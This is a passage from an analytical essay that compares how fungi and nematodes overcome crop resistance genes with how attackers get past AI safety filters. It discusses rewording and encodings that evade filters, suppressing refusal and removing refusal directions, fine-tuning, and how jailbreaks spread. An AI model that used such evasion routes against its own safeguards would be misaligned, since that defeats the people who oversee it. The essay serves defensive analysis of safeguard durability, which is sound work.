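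*Rlm4* and *Rlm7* also show why it isn't enough for a safeguard to watch for something the attacker can't do without. Both genes detect the same important protein, but a small change to it defeats only *Rlm4*. Similarly, a filter might look for information that every useful answer must contain, but recognise it only in its usual wording. Rewording that information would then defeat the filter.

A detector can reduce this weakness by responding to several parts of its target. The rice protein RGA5 touches the fungal protein AVR-Pia in more than one place, so it can often still recognise AVR-Pia after some mutations weaken the main point of contact. But some fungal isolates escape through a single mutation that abolishes the interaction, and most isolates in collections have lost the AVR-Pia gene.

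### Where the escaping variants come from

A variant that escapes a resistance gene may exist before farmers plant the gene or arise afterwards. If it already exists, it only has to become more common once the gene is planted. Wheat mildew provides evidence of both. The wheat gene *Pm8*, which breeders took from rye, came into wide use in the 1960s and failed in many countries within a few years. Kunz, Sotiropoulos and colleagues identified the matching mildew gene, *AvrPm8*, and examined it in 219 isolates from around the world (*The broad use of the Pm8 resistance gene in wheat*, 2023).

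They found 17 versions of the gene that *Pm8* can't detect. One, which differs from the detectable version by a single amino acid, occurs worldwide. The other 16 occur only in particular regions. Of 97 Chinese isolates, 74 had the worldwide version, 17 had one of eight local versions, and only 6 had the version that *Pm8* detects.

The worldwide mutation probably predates the use of *Pm8* in wheat. Kunz and colleagues found the same change in all five isolates they tested of the mildew that infects rye, a lineage that separated from wheat mildew about 200,000 years ago. A change to one letter of DNA can happen more than once, so this match isn't proof, but the mutation's wide distribution also suggests that it is old. The local versions look more recent, and most of them badly damage or destroy the gene. Kunz and colleagues suggest that mildew can lose *AvrPm8* without much harm.

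*The potato cyst nematode Globodera pallida overcomes major potato resistance* (Schaveling, te Molder and colleagues, 2026) reports more evidence of selection on existing variation, in a microscopic worm that feeds on potato roots. Potato varieties with the resistance *GpaV*, taken from a wild relative, came on the market about 30 years ago. The researchers examined 125 infestations sampled on farms between 2016 and 2021 and found that the ability to overcome *GpaV* was widespread. They argue that a new mutation would more likely have stayed in a few neighbouring places. This evidence is indirect, since a new mutation could also have travelled in soil or on seed potatoes.

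The genetic evidence is more direct. The researchers bred two worm populations on a resistant variety for several generations and tracked which DNA variants became more common. This led them to one region of the genome, where only one gene, *Gp-pat-1*, met all their criteria for a likely cause. When they partly silenced it, the worms did better on the resistant variety and no differently on a susceptible one, as expected if *Gp-pat-1* is an avirulence gene. But the silencing lowered the gene's activity by only about 28 per cent on average, and the reduction varied a lot.

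Like the worldwide version of *AvrPm8*, some forms of input that escaped AI safety filters already existed. People spoke rare languages and used computer encodings long before anyone built a safety filter.

New escapes arise differently in the two fields. Barley mildew produces so many spores that chance mutations are enough, without an intelligent search. Dreiseitl's figures allow an estimate of how often these mutations occur. Each colony makes about 300,000 spores, and roughly one spore in 100 million has a new mutation that escapes a given resistance gene. A square metre of barley has at least 500 shoots. With only ten colonies on each shoot, it would produce 1.5 billion spores, about 15 of them with a new escape mutation.

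People make far fewer attempts than pathogens do, but they can learn from each one. Testers of Anthropic's first pair of classifiers found about one serious flaw per 53,000 queries. This rate measures something different from a mutation rate, but it gives an idea of how much less trial and error a directed search needs.

A person can also keep an idea that doesn't work yet and combine it with another. A mutation that doesn't help a pathogen, or slightly harms it, is unlikely to become common before a second one arises. The advantage of a pyramid of resistance genes depends partly on this, so adding a layer to an AI safeguard may not multiply an attacker's difficulty as much as adding a gene multiplies a fungus's. *Interactive Alignment* acknowledges a similar limit to its comparison with bacteria, because AI agents can reason about the future.

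### How escapes spread

In the field, an escape spreads through reproduction. *Efficacy of Blackleg Major Resistance Genes in B. napus in Germany* reports that in central and northern Germany, the share of stem canker isolates able to overcome *Rlm7* rose from 0.9 to 17.6 per cent in five to seven years. It also reports that the share rose from 0 to 36 per cent within four years in an experiment under the greatest possible selection pressure.

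*Genome Structure and Reproductive Behaviour Influence the Evolutionary Potential* describes a trial of this kind at Grignon in France. Researchers planted about two thirds of the area with an *Rlm7* variety for four years, without rotating crops or ploughing in the infected stubble. Before the trial, at most 1.3 per cent of local isolates could overcome *Rlm7*. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues point out that resistance on ordinary farms lasted much longer than such experiments suggested. Paid attempts to break an AI safeguard may similarly show that it can be broken, but not how soon attackers will break it in practice.

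Barley mildew spreads faster because it produces many generations in a season and the wind can carry its spores for hundreds of kilometres. The Czech variety Spartan, released in 1977, scored 8.60 for mildew resistance on a scale where 9 is best. Within three years it covered almost a third of the country's barley area. The next year its score fell to 4.53, and by 1983 it was the most susceptible variety in the trials.

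A jailbreak can spread much faster than that, since anyone who has the text can send it to thousands of people in minutes. People can also download an altered model, and each copy is as good as the original. *Interactive Alignment* compares such copying to the transfer of plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, sometimes across species. AI agents can likewise pass strategies to each other in text, code or files, even if they have no common origin. Plasmid transfer is closer to how jailbreaks spread than the inheritance of a deletion in a fungus is.

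When one attacker can do serious damage, a low share of successful attackers is also much less reassuring than a low share of virulent spores. If 1 per cent of the spores around a field can escape a resistance gene, the gene still stops the other 99 per cent, and the farmer may lose little that year. If 1 per cent of attackers have a reliable jailbreak for a dangerous subject, the safeguard may already have failed at its main task.

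AI developers can repair a broken safeguard faster than plant breeders can, at least for hosted models. After the barley resistance gene *Mla13* failed in 1986, Czech farmers had no resistant commercial varieties to switch to until 1993, and they kept growing varieties with *Mla13* on a large scale. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within about two weeks. The developer of an open-weight model is worse off than the breeder because it can't replace copies it has already released.

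How far an escape spreads also depends on how many defences share a weakness. Schaveling and colleagues found that all the resistant potato varieties they tested carried *GpaV*. Worms bred on one of these varieties also did better on others, including some with stronger resistance. A farmer who switched varieties to slow the worms could easily have planted the same resistance again.

AI systems may also be more alike than they look, since Arditi and colleagues' method removed refusal from models of five families. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the problem in software security, where a flaw that an AI model tends to miss can get through every stage if the same model writes, reviews and tests a program. *Safety Cases* (2024) discusses jailbreaks that could pass from one AI system to another, and suggests that developers could argue for safety by showing that their systems have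 different weaknesses. The potato study suggests that developers would need to test for those differences directly, because the 30 varieties provided much less diversity than their number suggested.

### Single genes that last

Some crops have relied on one resistance gene for decades, so dependence on a single feature doesn't by itself make a defence fragile. But in *Genetics of resistance to Zymoseptoria tritici and applications to wheat breeding*, Brown, Chartrain and colleagues (2015) reviewed resistance to a leaf disease of wheat and concluded that strong resistance from one gene usually doesn't last, while partial resistance from many genes generally lasts longer. The single genes that have lasted are important exceptions and need an explanation.

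Barley's *mlo* is the best-known example. De Silva and Fernando report that it has protected European barley from powdery mildew for almost four decades. According to Dreiseitl, almost 96 per cent of the spring barley varieties registered in the Czech Republic from 2021 to 2023 had this resistance. Some experiments suggest that mildew can partly overcome it, but varieties with *mlo* have been the most resistant in Czech registration trials since 1985.

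*mlo* is a defective version of a gene whose normal product restrains the plant's immune defences, and it doesn't detect anything. De Silva and Fernando class the normal gene as a susceptibility gene, one that pathogens exploit to cause disease. In rice, the susceptibility gene *Xa13* makes a protein that transports sugar. A bacterium switches the gene on to feed itself, and a mutation that prevents this cuts off its sugar supply.

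A pathogen may need only to lose a gene to evade a detector, and genes are easy to lose. Across mildew isolates, for example, *AvrPm8* had been damaged in more than a dozen ways. When the plant instead lacks something that the pathogen exploits, there is no detector to evade, and the pathogen has to find another way to infect. That presumably requires a new ability, which is much less likely to arise from a random mutation.

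This explanation may not cover every durable gene. The wheat gene *Sr31* protected against stem rust for more than 30 years, and researchers don't know how it works. It lies on the same piece of rye chromosome as *Pm8*, so farmers grew the two genes in the same plants over the same areas. Yet *Pm8* broke down within a few years in many regions. Neither the number of genes nor the area planted can explain the difference. Kunz and colleagues point instead to how each gene works, how much the pathogen needs the molecule that the gene detects, and the pathogen's biology.

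The closest AI counterpart to a missing susceptibility gene is a model that lacks something an attack needs. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are an example, because an attacker had to supply the dangerous material that training had left out. Limiting what an agent can access works on the same principle. An assistant without access to a bank account can't make a payment, even if a message persuades it to try.

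Neither measure protects as broadly as *mlo*. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a message, and limits on access don't stop a model from explaining what it knows. Many susceptibility genes also help the plant, and De Silva and Fernando warn that breeders must take care not to harm it by disabling them. Developers face the same difficulty when dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science, or when an agent needs wide access to be useful.

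The normal *Mlo* protein restrains the plant's defences, so a second counterpart would be a filter that blocks more readily. Anthropic's strict prototype came close to this but refused too much ordinary traffic for everyday use, whereas farmers can grow *mlo* barley as a normal commercial crop. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can have such strong protection with so little loss of usefulness.

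### How close each case comes

The failure of keyword lists and early word-based classifiers closely matches the breakdown of a resistance gene. The attacker removes the one thing the detector responds to, with almost no effort, and the detector stays intact. The match is weaker for how escapes arise and spread, because people search for them deliberately and copy what works.

Current filters based on language models match the breakdown of a resistance gene less closely. They respond partly to meaning, and some disguises make the model's answers much worse, so *Rlm7* is a better comparison than *Rlm1*. Developers can also retrain these filters far faster than breeders can produce a new variety.

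Jailbreaks that suppress refusal while the model still detects harm match the tomato wilt fungus that carries Avr1. They match the simple gene-for-gene case poorly, because the harmful content is still in the message and the model detects it.

Removing the refusal direction resembles a laboratory experiment in which a researcher disables one of a plant's own genes to find out what it does. It is not a breakdown in the plant pathologist's sense. The comparison with the experiment helps in asking whether refusal depends on one component, but it doesn't help in predicting how long refusal will last in use, because no attacker has to evolve or evade anything.

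Fine-tuning is the weakest match. It changes the defended model, often through many weights at once, and in harmless fine-tuning nobody is targeting the safeguard. It resembles mislabelled seed only in its result, a product that has lost its protection without any outward sign.

Leaving dangerous material out of training is the closest match to *mlo*, because the attacker has to add something rather than hide something. But farmers have used *mlo* for decades, while the evidence for filtering training data comes from experiments on small models.
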